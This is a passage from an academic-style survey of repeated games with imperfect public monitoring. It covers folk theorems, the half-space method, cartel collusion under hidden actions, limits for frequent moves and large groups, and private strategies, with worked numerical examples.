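Anonymity prevents patient players from reaching efficiency in two situations. In the first, there are too few outcomes. With only two, every defection changes the probabilities in the same direction, so mixing cannot distinguish one partner's defection from another's. Two outcomes are still enough if efficiency lets one member of a team shirk, as in the rotation scheme of Kobayashi and colleagues. Adding outcomes does not help if a second defector always changes the probabilities in the same proportions as the first. In the second situation, the players restrict themselves to symmetric play. The memo quotes Fudenberg and colleagues as saying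 that "even slightly" asymmetric play would restore the folk theorem in the cartel models.

The ε scheme would be hard to use in practice because the evidence that separates the partners is very weak and player 2 has to be exactly indifferent, which requires everyone to know the signal probabilities and δ precisely. Cavounidis and colleagues proved a folk theorem whose equilibria work at every sufficiently high δ, but for noisy public signals the theorem requires a separate signal about each player, individual full rank and a public lottery.

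The strategies in the 1994 proof can also depend on signals from the distant past. Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, showed that the folk theorem still holds with limited memory if players have a public lottery and the signal distributions for all action combinations are linearly independent. The running example would need at least four signals, one for each combination. In their construction, players alternate between long phases of ordinary play and short phases in which they communicate through their actions which continuation payoffs come next. They can then forget the earlier history. The required memory is finite for each δ but grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

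### The half-space method

The folk theorem does not cover games in which the rank conditions fail, such as the original running example. Fudenberg and Levine's *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (1994) shows how to compute the limit of the PPE payoffs as δ approaches 1 in these games too.

Their method relies on the fact that patient players need only small changes in continuation payoffs. Over small distances, the smooth edge of a set is nearly a straight line, so the method can replace the unknown set of equilibrium payoffs with everything on one side of a line (a half-space, when there are more than two players).

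1. Choose a weight for each player, which may be negative.
2. Find the actions and promises that maximise the weighted sum of the players' payoffs. The promises must satisfy the value equation and the incentive constraints, and no promise may have a higher weighted sum than the payoffs it supports. The maximum is called the score for these weights.
3. Discard all payoffs whose weighted sum exceeds the score.
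4. Repeat for all possible weights and keep what remains.

The scores do not depend on δ, because the weighted averages that Abreu and colleagues used to adapt promises to a higher δ also work here. The remaining set contains every PPE payoff at every δ. If this set has full dimension, which for two players means positive area, the PPE payoffs fill it as δ approaches 1.

Three pairs of weights, with their mirror images, settle the original running example. The table measures losses in units of today's payoff.

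| Weights on players 1 and 2 | Who cooperates | Weighted payoff today | Loss from promises | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Both | 4 | 2/3 | 10/3 |
| 2 and 1 | Both | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 and −2.5 | Only player 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

The first score is the limit that the method of Radner and colleagues gives for the total payoff. With weights of 2 and 1, the partners do equally well if only player 2 cooperates. The weighted payoff is then 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, and no payoff is lost, because player 1 is already shirking and can receive whatever player 2 gives up.

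The third row measures how much player 1 can gain at player 2's expense. Player 2 works while player 1 shirks, so player 2 must get 5 units more after a good signal than after a bad one. Player 1 can get at most 10/3 more after a good signal, or player 1 would do better by working. The weighted sum of the promises must therefore be at least 2.5 × 5 − 10/3, or 9.17, lower after a good signal. Good signals occur in 60 percent of these periods.

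The payoffs that remain form a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (2.08, 0.83), (1.67, 1.67) and (0.83, 2.08). If the partners could see each other's actions, the corners would be (0, 0), (2.67, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2.67). The anonymous signal removes very unequal payoffs as well as efficient ones. In the three-signal game, by contrast, the score for equal weights is 4 because the transfers add up to zero.

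Fudenberg and Levine applied the method to a partnership in which the folk theorem fails. They also studied two competing capitalists whose efforts are hidden, and found that both can end up worse off if their firms merge and they split the profits.

The method originally required the remaining set to have full dimension. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi, 2007) removed this requirement. If the remaining payoffs all lie on a line, promised payoffs must lie on it too, so the procedure starts again with that restriction. With more players, it may have to restart several times, but it ends because each round reduces the dimension by at least one.

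In their example, three players each choose one of two actions, and everyone gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Players see all actions. The first round leaves every common payoff from 0 to 1. But whatever the players do, at least one can secure 1/4, and lowering this player's promised future payoff lowers the others' equally. The second round therefore leaves only the payoffs from 1/4 to 1.

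The same procedure applies to strongly symmetric equilibria, since they restrict promised payoffs to the line on which all players get the same payoff. In the running example, it gives the payoffs from 0 to 5/3, as before.

The extension also tests whether players can be exactly efficient at some δ below 1. This requires all promised payoffs on the equilibrium path to lie on one flat piece of the efficient frontier. If the procedure leaves any payoffs on that piece, patient players can attain those in its interior exactly. When the promised payoffs stay on the frontier even after deviations, the players never have a common interest in renegotiating, because no feasible payoffs are better for everyone. In the cartel example, by contrast, all the firms could gain by renegotiating the permanent price war.

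### Taking turns

In some games the payoff frontier has a long flat segment, and then even a single bad signal can be enough for patient players to reach efficiency. Suppose two users share a radio channel, and in each period each user either transmits or waits. A user who transmits alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both transmit, each gets only 0.1 because of interference, so both would transmit if they played only once. The efficient arrangement is to take turns, which gives them a total of 1 per period. At the end of each period both users see whether there was a disturbance, which has probability 0.1 if one user transmits and 0.5 if both do.

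The schedule identifies a suspect after a disturbance, even though a disturbance looks the same whichever user caused it. The user whose turn it is has no reason to deviate, so the suspect is always the user who should have waited. That user gains 0.1(1 − δ) by transmitting and raises the probability of a disturbance by 0.4, so reducing the waiting user's future share by 0.25(1 − δ)/δ after a disturbance is enough to deter this. The other user receives what the suspect loses, so the total stays at 1.

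The users can divide the total only in ways that give each a share of at least 0.225. Let s be the lowest share the arrangement allows, and suppose the waiting user has it. That user gets nothing today, so the expected future share must be s/δ. A disturbance puts the share 0.225(1 − δ)/δ below that average. The share after a disturbance must still be at least s, which requires s to be at least 0.225. Every division that meets this limit is a PPE payoff if δ is at least 0.656. The users can find the schedule as they go by giving each turn to the user with the larger promised share. At δ = 0.9, a user who starts with a share of 0.5 and waits has a share of 0.558 after a quiet period and 0.531 after a disturbance, and transmits next in either case.

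van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2013), in *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring*, proved general results of this kind. They assume that each player has one most preferred combination of actions and that every other combination gives payoffs below the flat surface through these favourites. The signal must distinguish following the plan from a profitable deviation, but it need not distinguish one player's deviation from another's. Two signals are enough, even with infinitely many actions. They give an explicit minimum for δ and a procedure with which each player can compute the next action separately. With two players, there is also a δ beyond which more patience adds no new efficient payoffs. In the channel example, the lowest share is 0.225 at every δ from 0.656 upward.

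The folk theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues does not identify an equilibrium at any particular δ and covers efficient payoffs only as a limit. The 2007 procedure finds all the exactly efficient payoffs in the interior of a flat piece, but van der Schaar and colleagues note that it gives no conditions under which any exist. Their own theorem gives much more information about the games it covers, but it covers fewer games and does not apply to the running example.

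Firms can use similar favours when they hide their costs instead of their actions. In *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 2001), each firm's cost changes randomly from period to period and only that firm knows it, while all firms see all prices. The cartel's profit is highest when the firm with the lowest cost serves the market, but this tempts a firm with a high cost to pretend that its cost is low.

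For instance, suppose a buyer pays 10 for a unit of the product, and each of two firms has a cost of 2 or 6 with equal probability. The firm that reports the lower cost makes the sale, and the firms share it if their reports are the same. A high-cost firm that reports a low cost sells an extra half unit, whatever the other firm reports, and gains 2. A low-cost firm that reports a high cost sells half a unit less and loses 4. If the reports differ, the firms can promise a larger future market share to the firm that reported the high cost. A promise worth between 2 and 4 in today's profit makes both types of firm report truthfully. The firms can deliver the larger share in periods when their costs are equal, since total profit then does not depend on who makes the sale.

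Athey and Bagwell proved that with finitely many possible costs, firms can attain exactly the highest possible cartel profit when δ is above some threshold below 1. Firms return to one-period competition if anyone charges a price that matches no possible report, but this never happens in equilibrium. In their later work on persistent costs, firms with two possible cost levels can reach the highest profit only if they are patient relative to how long cost differences last. If costs never change, the firms are patient enough, and the distribution of costs satisfies a condition, the best they can do is charge the same price and share the market equally, whatever their costs.

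### How much patience, and how much information

Folk theorems hold the signal fixed and let δ approach 1. How high δ must be depends on how informative the signal is, and this dependence becomes important when information shrinks along with the length of a period or when a group grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a limit on incentives that involves both:

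deviation gain ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].

The deviation gain is what a player gains, on average over the game, by switching actions within a single period. The payoff variance measures how much the player's one-period payoffs vary over the game. Both measures give later periods less weight. Detectability is the sum, over all signals, of the squared change in a signal's probability divided by its original probability. For a defection from mutual cooperation in the original running example, it is 0.3²/0.9 + 0.3²/0.1 = 1.

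The proof has three steps. The first shows that a deviation is unprofitable only if continuation payoffs vary with the signal, and that they must vary more when the deviation is harder to detect. In the running example at δ = 0.9, their variance must be at least 0.0123, which is exactly the variance produced by the fall of 10/27 after one signal in ten. The second step adds up these variances over time. Promised payoffs must eventually become actual payoffs, so actual payoffs must vary enough to deliver all the promised variation. The last step averages over all periods.

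Earlier limits came from analyzing each history separately and grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). This one grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ), so going from δ = 0.9 to 0.999 raises it by a factor of about 10 instead of 100. It grows more slowly because players can create strong incentives at one moment by making much of the future depend on it, but this weakens the incentives at other moments.

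Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the limit to a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and there is a separate signal about each player. If each signal is correct with probability 0.6 and δ is 0.9, the players' average payoff cannot exceed 0.867. This holds for every Nash equilibrium, including those with private strategies or private signals, and even if a neutral mediator collects the signals and tells the players what to do.

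The limit does not depend on whether the signal shows who deviated. In the original running example, suppose the partners always cooperate together or defect together. Under the limit, they must defect in at least 2.8 percent of periods at δ = 0.9 and 0.25 percent at δ = 0.99, with later periods again counting for less. The best PPE payoff of 5/3 corresponds to defecting in 16.7 percent of periods at both values of δ. The rest of the loss arises because the signal does not show which partner deviated.

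The converse result therefore assumes either a separate public signal about each player or a form of pairwise identifiability that holds by a margin. Then, if detectability is large compared with 1 − δ, players can sustain all payoffs above the one-period equilibria except those very close to the edge of the set. If detectability is small compared with 1 − δ, every Nash equilibrium is close to one-period play. The converse also requires that no signal be extremely rare, because a punishment attached to a very rare signal would have to be too large to deliver. The same threshold works for all signals that meet these conditions, unlike in the 1994 theorem.

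There is a wide gap between a "large" ratio of detectability to 1 − δ and a "small" one. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with very short periods, the players can get 0.9 each only if the ratio is at least 2, but Sugaya and Wolitzky can guarantee that payoff only when the ratio is at least 339. They attribute part of the gap to the generality of their bound, which uses none of this game's special features.

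They also report that, when the signal is fixed, the edge of the PPE set approaches the edge of the feasible set at a rate proportional to √(1 − δ) as players become more patient. Halving the remaining distance therefore requires 1 − δ to fall to a quarter of its value. Hörner and Takahashi asked in 2016 whether private strategies or private signals could make this faster, and an extension of the limit on incentives shows that they cannot do so significantly.

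## Limit results for frequent moves and large groups

The folk theorems keep the signal fixed while δ approaches 1. But if δ is close to 1 only because players can revise their choices often, each signal covers a shorter time and carries less information. In a large group, players may be patient, but one shared signal reveals little about any single member. In both cases, collective punishment can fail entirely, while transfers of future payoffs may still work.

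### Good news and bad news

Let r be the annual interest rate and Δ the length of a period in years, so that δ = e^(−rΔ). A lower interest rate and a shorter period both bring δ closer to 1, and the two changes have the same effect if players see each other's actions. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991), the source of the loss formula, showed that the two changes have different effects when the signal is noisy.

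The players see one kind of event, which arrives at random times. The events may be bad news, such as accidents, which become more frequent when somebody defects, or good news, such as breakthroughs, which become more frequent when everybody cooperates.

Suppose the payoffs in the running example are yearly rates, and accidents occur 0.1 times a year if both partners cooperate and 0.4 times if one defects. In a short period of length Δ, the probability of an accident is about 0.1Δ or 0.4Δ. Both probabilities shrink with Δ, but the likelihood ratio stays at 4. False alarms therefore lower each partner's payoff by 1/3, from 2, and patient partners can keep about 5/3 each however often they move.

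Suppose instead that the partners see breakthroughs, which occur 0.4 times a year if both cooperate and 0.1 times if one defects. Punishing a breakthrough would encourage defection, so they have to punish when nothing happens. In a short period nothing usually happens, whatever they do. The likelihood ratio of no news is e^(0.3Δ), which is 1.35 for a period of one year. The loss formula gives a loss of 2.9, more than the 2 that cooperation is worth. If the partners always act alike, they cannot cooperate at all when periods are shorter than 1.35 years.

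A third kind of signal moves continuously, like a price that fluctuates without jumps. The usual model is Brownian motion, in which the change over any period has a normal distribution. Suppose a year of defection by one partner lowers the signal by one standard deviation of its yearly noise. The table shows the most each partner can get at r = 0.1 if both always act alike and do not randomise their actions.

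| Length of a period, in years | Accidents | Breakthroughs | Continuous signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.57 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 0.25 | 1.72 | 0 | 1.63 |
| 0.05 | 1.68 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |

Longer periods help because the partners can collect more evidence before they decide whether to punish. With periods of a year, for example, they can punish almost exclusively after two or more accidents, which are 13 times as likely when one partner defects. Very long periods are harmful, however, because the partners discount the next period too heavily. If they could move only once in ten years, neither accidents nor breakthroughs could support cooperation.

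### Why continuous information defeats collective punishment

In the last row of the table, the threat of punishment is too weak to deter defection, even though very low readings of a normally distributed signal are strong evidence of it. With periods of 0.01 years, one defection shifts the reading by only a tenth of a standard deviation. To keep the loss from false alarms below 2, the partners can punish only when the reading is almost 3.9 standard deviations below its average. One defection then raises the probability of punishment by less than 0.00003. The harshest punishment, permanent defection, lowers a partner's payoff by at most 2 a year, or 20 in total at an interest rate of 10 percent. Defecting for one period therefore gains a partner 0.01 but adds less than 0.0006 to the expected loss from punishment.

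Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) proved a result of this kind for a cartel of two firms in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*. The market works as in Green and Porter's model, except that the firms choose new outputs every Δ units of time and the noise in the price is Brownian. The demand curve is smooth and slopes downward, and both firms have the same constant unit cost. As Δ goes to zero with r fixed, the highest equilibrium profits fall to the Cournot level. If instead r goes to zero with Δ fixed, the firms can get as close to full collusion as they like.

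The firms would do better if they could agree to start a price war only when the sum of two periods' prices is low, because testing each price separately causes more false alarms for the same deterrence. But a firm sees the first price before it chooses its second output. After a high first price, it can overproduce with little risk of a war. After a low one, both firms cut back to avoid a war, so each expects its rival to share the cost of cutting back and is more willing to overproduce at the start. Being able to react would help a single decision maker, but it hurts two rivals because each relies on the other's reaction.

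In one example, prices under collusion and under competition are easy to tell apart at a glance, but collusion is still impossible when firms see prices continuously and react quickly.

### Transfers between two firms

Firms could try to avoid price wars by making transfers after low prices, either in money or in future market share. The cartel example from earlier shows why this fails when the price depends only on total output. The expected price there is 120 minus total output Q, and production costs nothing. A firm with output q gains 120 − Q − q today from each additional unit. Suppose that a lower price triggers transfers from firm 1 to firm 2, so that each extra unit from either firm costs firm 1 an expected amount t and brings firm 2 the same amount. The firms then choose outputs such that

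120 − Q − q₁ = t and 120 − Q − q₂ = −t.

Adding the two equations gives 240 − 3Q = 0, so Q is 80 whatever t is. This is the Cournot total, so the firms still earn a joint profit of 3,200 instead of 3,600. The transfers shift output from firm 1 to firm 2 without changing the total. Closing one firm does not help either, because transfers large enough to stop firm 1 from producing would induce firm 2 to produce at least 80 units.

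The users who shared a radio channel avoided this problem because the user whose turn it was to transmit was already doing so and could do nothing more. But a firm that benefits from low prices can always produce a little more. Sannikov and Skrzypacz therefore attribute their result to the combination of a one-dimensional signal and a continuum of possible outputs, and note that a failure of identifiability alone would not produce it. To restrict output, the firms have to lower their joint future profits after some prices, and frequent moves make this too costly.

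The impossibility result covers symmetric and asymmetric PPE, with or without money transfers. Sannikov and Skrzypacz extend it to increasing costs, capacity limits, more than two firms, some private strategies and prices that are correlated over time. They also apply it to partnerships in which the outcome depends on the sum of efforts, provided the marginal cost of effort is not too concave. If there are separate but highly correlated signals about the two firms, limited collusion may be possible. The result does not cover markets where news arrives in sudden events or where firms must commit to their outputs for a long time.

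In 2010, Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied general two-player games with frequent moves in which information has both a continuous part and sudden jumps. They found that players can use jumps for both collective punishment and transfers, but can use continuous information only for transfers. As the example with breakthroughs shows, collective punishment works only with jumps that become more likely after a deviation.

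The difference comes from how quickly the losses shrink with Δ. With continuous information, a deviation in a shorter period brings a smaller gain but is also harder to detect, so the necessary swing in future payoffs shrinks only in proportion to √Δ. Collective punishment loses value roughly in proportion to the swing. A transfer, as before, loses value in proportion to the square of the swing, and therefore to Δ. The weight on today's payoff, 1 − δ, also shrinks in proportion to Δ. As Δ falls, the loss from transfers therefore stays in proportion to this weight, while the loss from collective punishment keeps growing relative to it.

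The 2010 paper also contains a folk theorem for the case in which both the period length and the interest rate go to zero. In their 2023 paper on monitoring and discounting, Sugaya and Wolitzky extend it to any number of players. They also explain why the interest rate matters even when players move very often. For both kinds of information, detectability per period is proportional to Δ and 1 − δ is close to rΔ. Their ratio therefore depends on r, not Δ, so moving more often does not improve the information relative to the players' patience.

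### One player among many

A market with a million sellers can have very different equilibria from one with infinitely many. With infinitely many sellers, one seller's deviation has no effect on the market price, so nobody can punish it. If there are a million sellers and no noise, the effect is tiny, but sellers can observe it exactly, and the folk theorem applies.

Edward Green in 1980 and Hamid Sabourian in 1990 removed this jump by assuming that the signal is noisy, so that a small change in the distribution of actions changes the signal's probabilities only slightly. They showed that, at a fixed δ, play becomes approximately myopic as the group grows, with players doing nearly what is best for them in the current period. Green considered only trigger strategies. In both papers, payoffs depend on how many players take each action, not on which players take it.

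Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer in 1998 and al-Najjar and Smorodinsky in 2000 and 2001 allowed players to differ. They assumed that independent noise affects each player's action and that the number of possible signals is fixed. Only a few players can then have much influence on the signal, so the others have little reason to do anything except maximize their current payoffs.

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, replaced these limit results with an explicit bound. They borrowed a condition called differential privacy, which computer scientists use to ensure that published statistics reveal little about any one person. A signal is (ε, γ)-differentially private if a change in one player's action can raise the probability of any event from p to at most e^ε × p + γ. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, one deviation then changes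 a player's expected continuation payoff by at most about ε + γ. In any PPE, no player can therefore gain more than

(ε + γ) × δ/(1 − δ)

from a one-period deviation, after any history.

For example, suppose an inspector publishes the actions of 10 out of 10,000 players, drawn at random each period. One player's action affects the published list with probability 0.001, so ε is 0 and γ is 0.001. At δ = 0.99, no player gives up more than 0.099 per period in any equilibrium. Pai and colleagues also applied the bound to a version of Green and Porter's market in which the price depends on the average output of n firms. When n is large and δ is fixed, each firm produces nearly what is best for it in the current period.

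The bound also limits bad equilibria. In a large group with such a signal, players cannot use threats to sustain outcomes worse than one-period play. The range of possible equilibria shrinks at both ends, so the theory makes sharper predictions for large groups than for small ones.

### How much information a large group needs

These results fix δ and let the group grow. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, let patience, group size and information change together. In their model, each player's action produces an individual outcome, such as success or failure at a task, with noise that is independent across players. Every outcome has probability at least π, whatever the player does. The public signal depends only on these outcomes.

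They measure information by the channel capacity C, which is the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the individual outcomes that the signal can bring. A signal with K possible values has a capacity of at most log K, so a good-or-bad signal has at most log 2, or 0.69. If ū is the largest possible difference between a player's one-period payoffs, then in every Nash equilibrium the average gain from a one-period deviation is at most

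√[ δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ] × √2 (1 − 2π)/π × ū.

Cooperation is therefore impossible when (1 − δ)N/C is large. The proof starts from the 2023 bound, in which incentives depend on how detectable a deviation is.

- A player's action affects the signal only through that player's noisy outcome. The deviation is therefore detectable only to the extent that the signal is informative about that outcome.
- Because the outcomes are independent, the amounts of information that the signal carries about each of them add up to at most C. The average player's share is at most C/N.

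Suppose each member of a public fund gets the fraction of members who contribute, minus 0.5 if they contribute. In a large group, a member gains about 0.5 by not contributing, and payoffs range over about 1.5. Suppose also that each member's outcome is wrong with probability 0.1. If the public signal can only be good or bad, full contribution by 10,000 members requires 1/(1 − δ), roughly the number of periods that matter to a player, to be at least 14. For a million members, it must be at least 1,250. The older limits, which treat each history separately, would give a much weaker restriction.

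For a given level of patience, the information a group needs therefore grows in proportion to its size. A market price, a team's total output or the state of a shared fishery cannot provide enough information for a large group, because the capacity of such a signal does not grow with the group. On a platform like eBay, C does grow in proportion to N, because each seller has a separate rating.

The bound applies to the average member, so a few members can still have strong incentives. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of one seller and many buyers. Only the seller is tempted to cheat by supplying low quality, so one signal about the seller is enough for any number of buyers. If the seller and the buyers each make mistakes with probability 0.1, all of them can get 0.875 out of a possible 1 whenever δ is at least 0.59.

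### Random auditing

Their folk theorem shows that the bound is nearly the best possible. Suppose that in every period each member's individual outcome becomes public with probability η, independently of the others. The capacity C of this signal is proportional to ηN. If (1 − δ)N log(N)/C goes to zero, the group can sustain all payoffs that are better for everyone than one-period equilibrium play, except those near the edge of this set. Cooperation is impossible if (1 − δ)N/C goes to infinity, so the gap between the two results is only a factor of log N.

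The number of audits a member can expect over the periods that matter, η/(1 − δ), has to be large compared with log N. Log N is 9.2 for 10,000 members and 13.8 for a million, so the larger group needs to audit each member only about 1.5 times as often to keep the same ratio.

The proof of the folk theorem divides time into long blocks. Within a block, each member collects credits or debits that depend only on their own audited outcomes, and the group settles them by choosing different target payoffs for the next block. The balances usually stay small because lucky and unlucky outcomes average out, but occasionally a member's balance becomes too large to settle, and then everyone's play in that block has to change. The probability that this happens to at least one member rises with N, and keeping it small requires the additional factor of log N.

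Sugaya and Wolitzky could not use the 1994 proof of Fudenberg and colleagues. In a large group, small changes in every member's promised payoff add up to a large overall change, and the promised payoffs can then fall outside the set of equilibrium payoffs. Their proof requires the public signal to consist of independent signals, one about each member. They do not know whether the theorem holds without this assumption.

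### Tail tests

Collective punishment in a large group requires far more patience. Sugaya and Wolitzky study equilibria in which all promised payoffs lie on one line, so that either everybody gains and loses together or two fixed groups have opposite interests. They call these co-linear equilibria (team equilibria in an earlier draft). Strongly symmetric equilibria are a special case.

In the best equilibrium of this kind, the group applies a tail test and punishes everyone if the number of good outcomes is too low. Suppose all members cooperate, and let z be the cutoff, measured in standard deviations from the expected number. A member who defects makes a difference only if the other members' outcomes leave the group exactly at the cutoff. In a large group the probability of being pivotal in this way is about

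φ(z)/√(π(1 − π)N),

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The probability that the group fails the test by accident is Φ(z), the area under the curve below z. If ν is the gain from defecting and τ the size of the punishment, a working test must satisfy two conditions.

- **Deterrence:** the probability of being pivotal times τ must be at least ν.
- **Affordability:** the probability of failing times τ must be at most ū, because the expected punishment cannot exceed the range of payoffs.

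Dividing the first condition by the second gives

φ(z)/Φ(z) ≥ ν√(π(1 − π)N)/ū.

For low cutoffs, the left side is close to |z|. The cutoff must therefore move away from the average in proportion to √N, and the probability of being pivotal shrinks exponentially with N. The punishment must grow at the same rate but can never exceed ū/(1 − δ), so 1/(1 − δ) must be exponentially large in N.

In the public fund, 10 percent of outcomes are bad even when everybody contributes. In a large group, the losses from punishment are tolerable only if the group waits to punish until about 13 percent of outcomes are bad. Chance alone often produces that share among 100 members but almost never among 10,000. The table shows the smallest 1/(1 − δ) that meets both conditions, calculated from exact probabilities instead of the normal approximation.

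| Members | Smallest 1/(1 − δ) for collective punishment |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 330 |
| 2,000 | 44,000 |
| 10,000 | about 10²¹ |

If the members meet monthly, a group of 1,000 has to care about events 27 years away, and a group of 2,000 about events more than 3,600 years away.

Better information does not help, because the calculation already assumes that everybody sees every individual outcome. The group can use this information only to decide whether to punish everyone, and a good-or-bad signal would work just as well.

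Collusion fails with frequent moves for the same reason. A shorter period makes the average price over the period noisier, with a variance proportional to 1/(1 − δ). Under normal noise, the punishment in a tail test must grow exponentially with this variance, but the largest available punishment grows only linearly.

Targeted sanctions avoid the problem because each member's audit result depends mainly on that member's own action. Suppose the fund audits 5 percent of its members in each period, and not contributing raises a member's probability of a bad public outcome from 0.005 to 0.045. A penalty worth 12.5 in future payoffs then deters members from withholding contributions, whether the group has 100 members or 10,000. Most members go unaudited in any period, but nobody knows in advance who will be audited. If the group transfers the penalties to other members, false alarms do not lower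 its total payoff.

Sugaya and Wolitzky think that actual large groups work this way. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers has more than 7,000 members and controls over 90 percent of Canadian production. It monitors each producer's sales, and violators can be searched, fined and eventually lose their farms. Fear of a price war does not seem to be why producers comply. David Hume suggested a similar contrast in the eighteenth century, writing that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows that his own failure would end the project, but a thousand people cannot.

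### What independent noise leaves out

The results on collective punishment and limited information depend on noise that affects each member separately. Suppose instead that a group of any size sees a bad signal with probability 0.1 when nobody defects and 0.4 when anybody does. As in the running example, cooperation is worth 2 to each member, and a member gains 1 by defecting. One defector has the same effect on the signal in a group of a million as in a group of two, so patient members can get 5/3 each, as two partners can.

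This arrangement fails when members make mistakes. If each member defects by accident with probability 0.01, all 1,000 members of a group cooperate in only about 4 periods out of 100,000. In the other periods at least one member defects, so one more defection does not change the signal.

The bound also depends on the size of the individual noise. In the public fund, reducing the probability of a wrong outcome from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the smallest 1/(1 − δ) for a million members with a good-or-bad signal from 1,250 to about 9. The bound is therefore informative about groups whose members often make mistakes or have bad luck, but much less so about groups of careful members.

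Sugaya and Wolitzky allow for some correlation in the noise. If members are split into groups of K people and each group shares its noise, the bound holds with KC in place of C. If all N members share the same noise, the bound does not depend on group size. Whether a version of the results holds under weaker forms of dependence is an open question. The bound of Pai and colleagues does not require individual noise, but it applies only if each player has a small effect on the signal. A market price in a large industry meets this condition, while a signal that shows whether anybody defected does not.

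## Models with private strategies, delayed information, messages and payments

The limit of 5/3 for each partner in the running example holds when the partners act only on the public signal, see it at the end of every period, and cannot send messages or pay each other. Economists have relaxed each of these assumptions, and some matter much more than others.

### Punishing only after one's own defection

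A partner who randomises knows which action they took, while the other partner does not. This can change what they can infer from a bad signal. The earlier game has the payoffs of the running example, but the probability of a bad signal is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9 when none, one or both partners defect. A partner who cooperated learns little from a bad signal, which is only twice as likely if the other defected. A partner who defected learns much more, because a bad signal is then 4.5 times as likely if the other also defected. With public strategies, partners who always act alike get at most about 1.04 each in this game.

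Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, used this kind of difference to build an equilibrium in private strategies. Each player moves between two states that the other cannot see. In the game above, such a plan can work as follows.

- In the rewarding state, a player cooperates but defects with a small probability ε. The player moves to the punishing state only after defecting and then seeing a bad signal.
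- In the punishing state, a player defects. After a good signal, the player returns to the rewarding state with probability ε.

Nobody reacts to a bad signal after cooperating, so the false alarms that follow mutual cooperation cost nothing.

Suppose player 2 is in the rewarding state. If player 1 cooperates, player 2 starts punishing with probability 0.2ε, and if player 1 defects, with probability 0.9ε. The loss formula with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 gives an expected loss of 1/3.5, or 0.286. Player 2's own lapses cost player 1 another 3ε, because a defection by player 2 lowers player 1's payoff by 3 whatever player 1 does. Each partner therefore gets

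2 − 0.286 − 3ε.

Punishments are rare when ε is small, so each one has to be severe. At δ = 0.9 the partners need an ε of 0.137 and get a payoff of 1.30 each. At δ = 0.99 they need an ε of only 0.009 and get 1.69 each. Their payoffs approach 1.71 as δ approaches 1.

The partners are willing to follow this plan because each one's future payoff depends on the other's state, not their own. Whatever state player 2 is in, the plan makes player 1 indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and vice versa. So neither has to guess the other's state, and each is willing to defect occasionally to test the other. Theorists call equilibria with this property belief-free.

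The same plan is useless in the running example. When one partner defects, the bad signal is less informative about the other, whose defection raises its probability only from 0.4 to 0.6, a ratio of 1.5. The formula then gives a loss of 2, the entire gain from cooperation. Punishing only after one's own cooperation uses the higher ratio of 4, but the loss is again 1/3. No plan in which each partner's state alone determines the other's payoff gives more than 5/3.

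Whether private strategies help thus depends on how the two efforts combine. Obara found a sequence of partnership games in which an equilibrium in private strategies approaches the efficient outcome, while all PPE payoffs shrink towards those of the one-period game. Suppose, for example, that a lone defection in the game above left the probability of the bad signal at 0.1 instead of raising it to 0.2. Partners who use public strategies could then detect a defection only when both defected, so they would have to defect often, and the best symmetric payoff would fall from 1.04 to 0.78. The limit for the two-state plan would rise from 1.71 to 1.875, because a partner who had just defected would find a bad signal nine times as likely if the other had defected too. *Less is More* (Kandori and Obara, 2003) presents a prisoner's dilemma in which the set of equilibrium payoffs expands and approaches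 full efficiency as the public signal becomes less sensitive to the players' actions.

Whether a strategy counts as public also depends on when players randomise. *Equivalence of public mixed-strategies and private behavior strategies* (2002) shows that restricting players to public strategies loses nothing if they may randomise once, before the game, over complete plans. In the two-state equilibrium, a player could toss all the coins in advance, and the resulting plan would depend only on the public signals. The other player could not see the coins, just as they cannot see the player's private memory of past actions when the player randomises period by period.

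### Secrets in games with two periods

Private strategies can help even when a game lasts only two periods. Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi (2001), in *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, give three examples in which an equilibrium in private strategies is better for everyone than any PPE. It is also better than anything the players could achieve if they saw each other's actions.

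In the first example, two players choose among three actions. Both get 0 if they match, and otherwise one gets 2 and the other 1. In the only equilibrium of the one-period game, each player chooses each action with probability 1/3 and gets 1 on average. They play this way in the first period. A public signal then rules out some combinations of actions without showing what either player did. After one of the three signals, the players know that they did not match, so each repeats the same action and they avoid matching again. After either of the other two, both shift by one step in opposite directions, which also prevents a match. The average payoff in the second period is therefore 1.5. If the players had seen each other's actions, they would have had no private information to coordinate with and would have got 1 again.

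The second example contains a punishment that the punisher does not know about. The one-period game has a single equilibrium, which gives each player 3. A different combination of actions would give both players 10, but player 1 would gain 1 by deviating from it. In the first period, player 2 tosses a coin to choose between two versions of the good action, which have the same payoffs as long as player 1 cooperates. The public signal is unrelated to the coin if player 1 cooperates, but always matches it if player 1 deviates.

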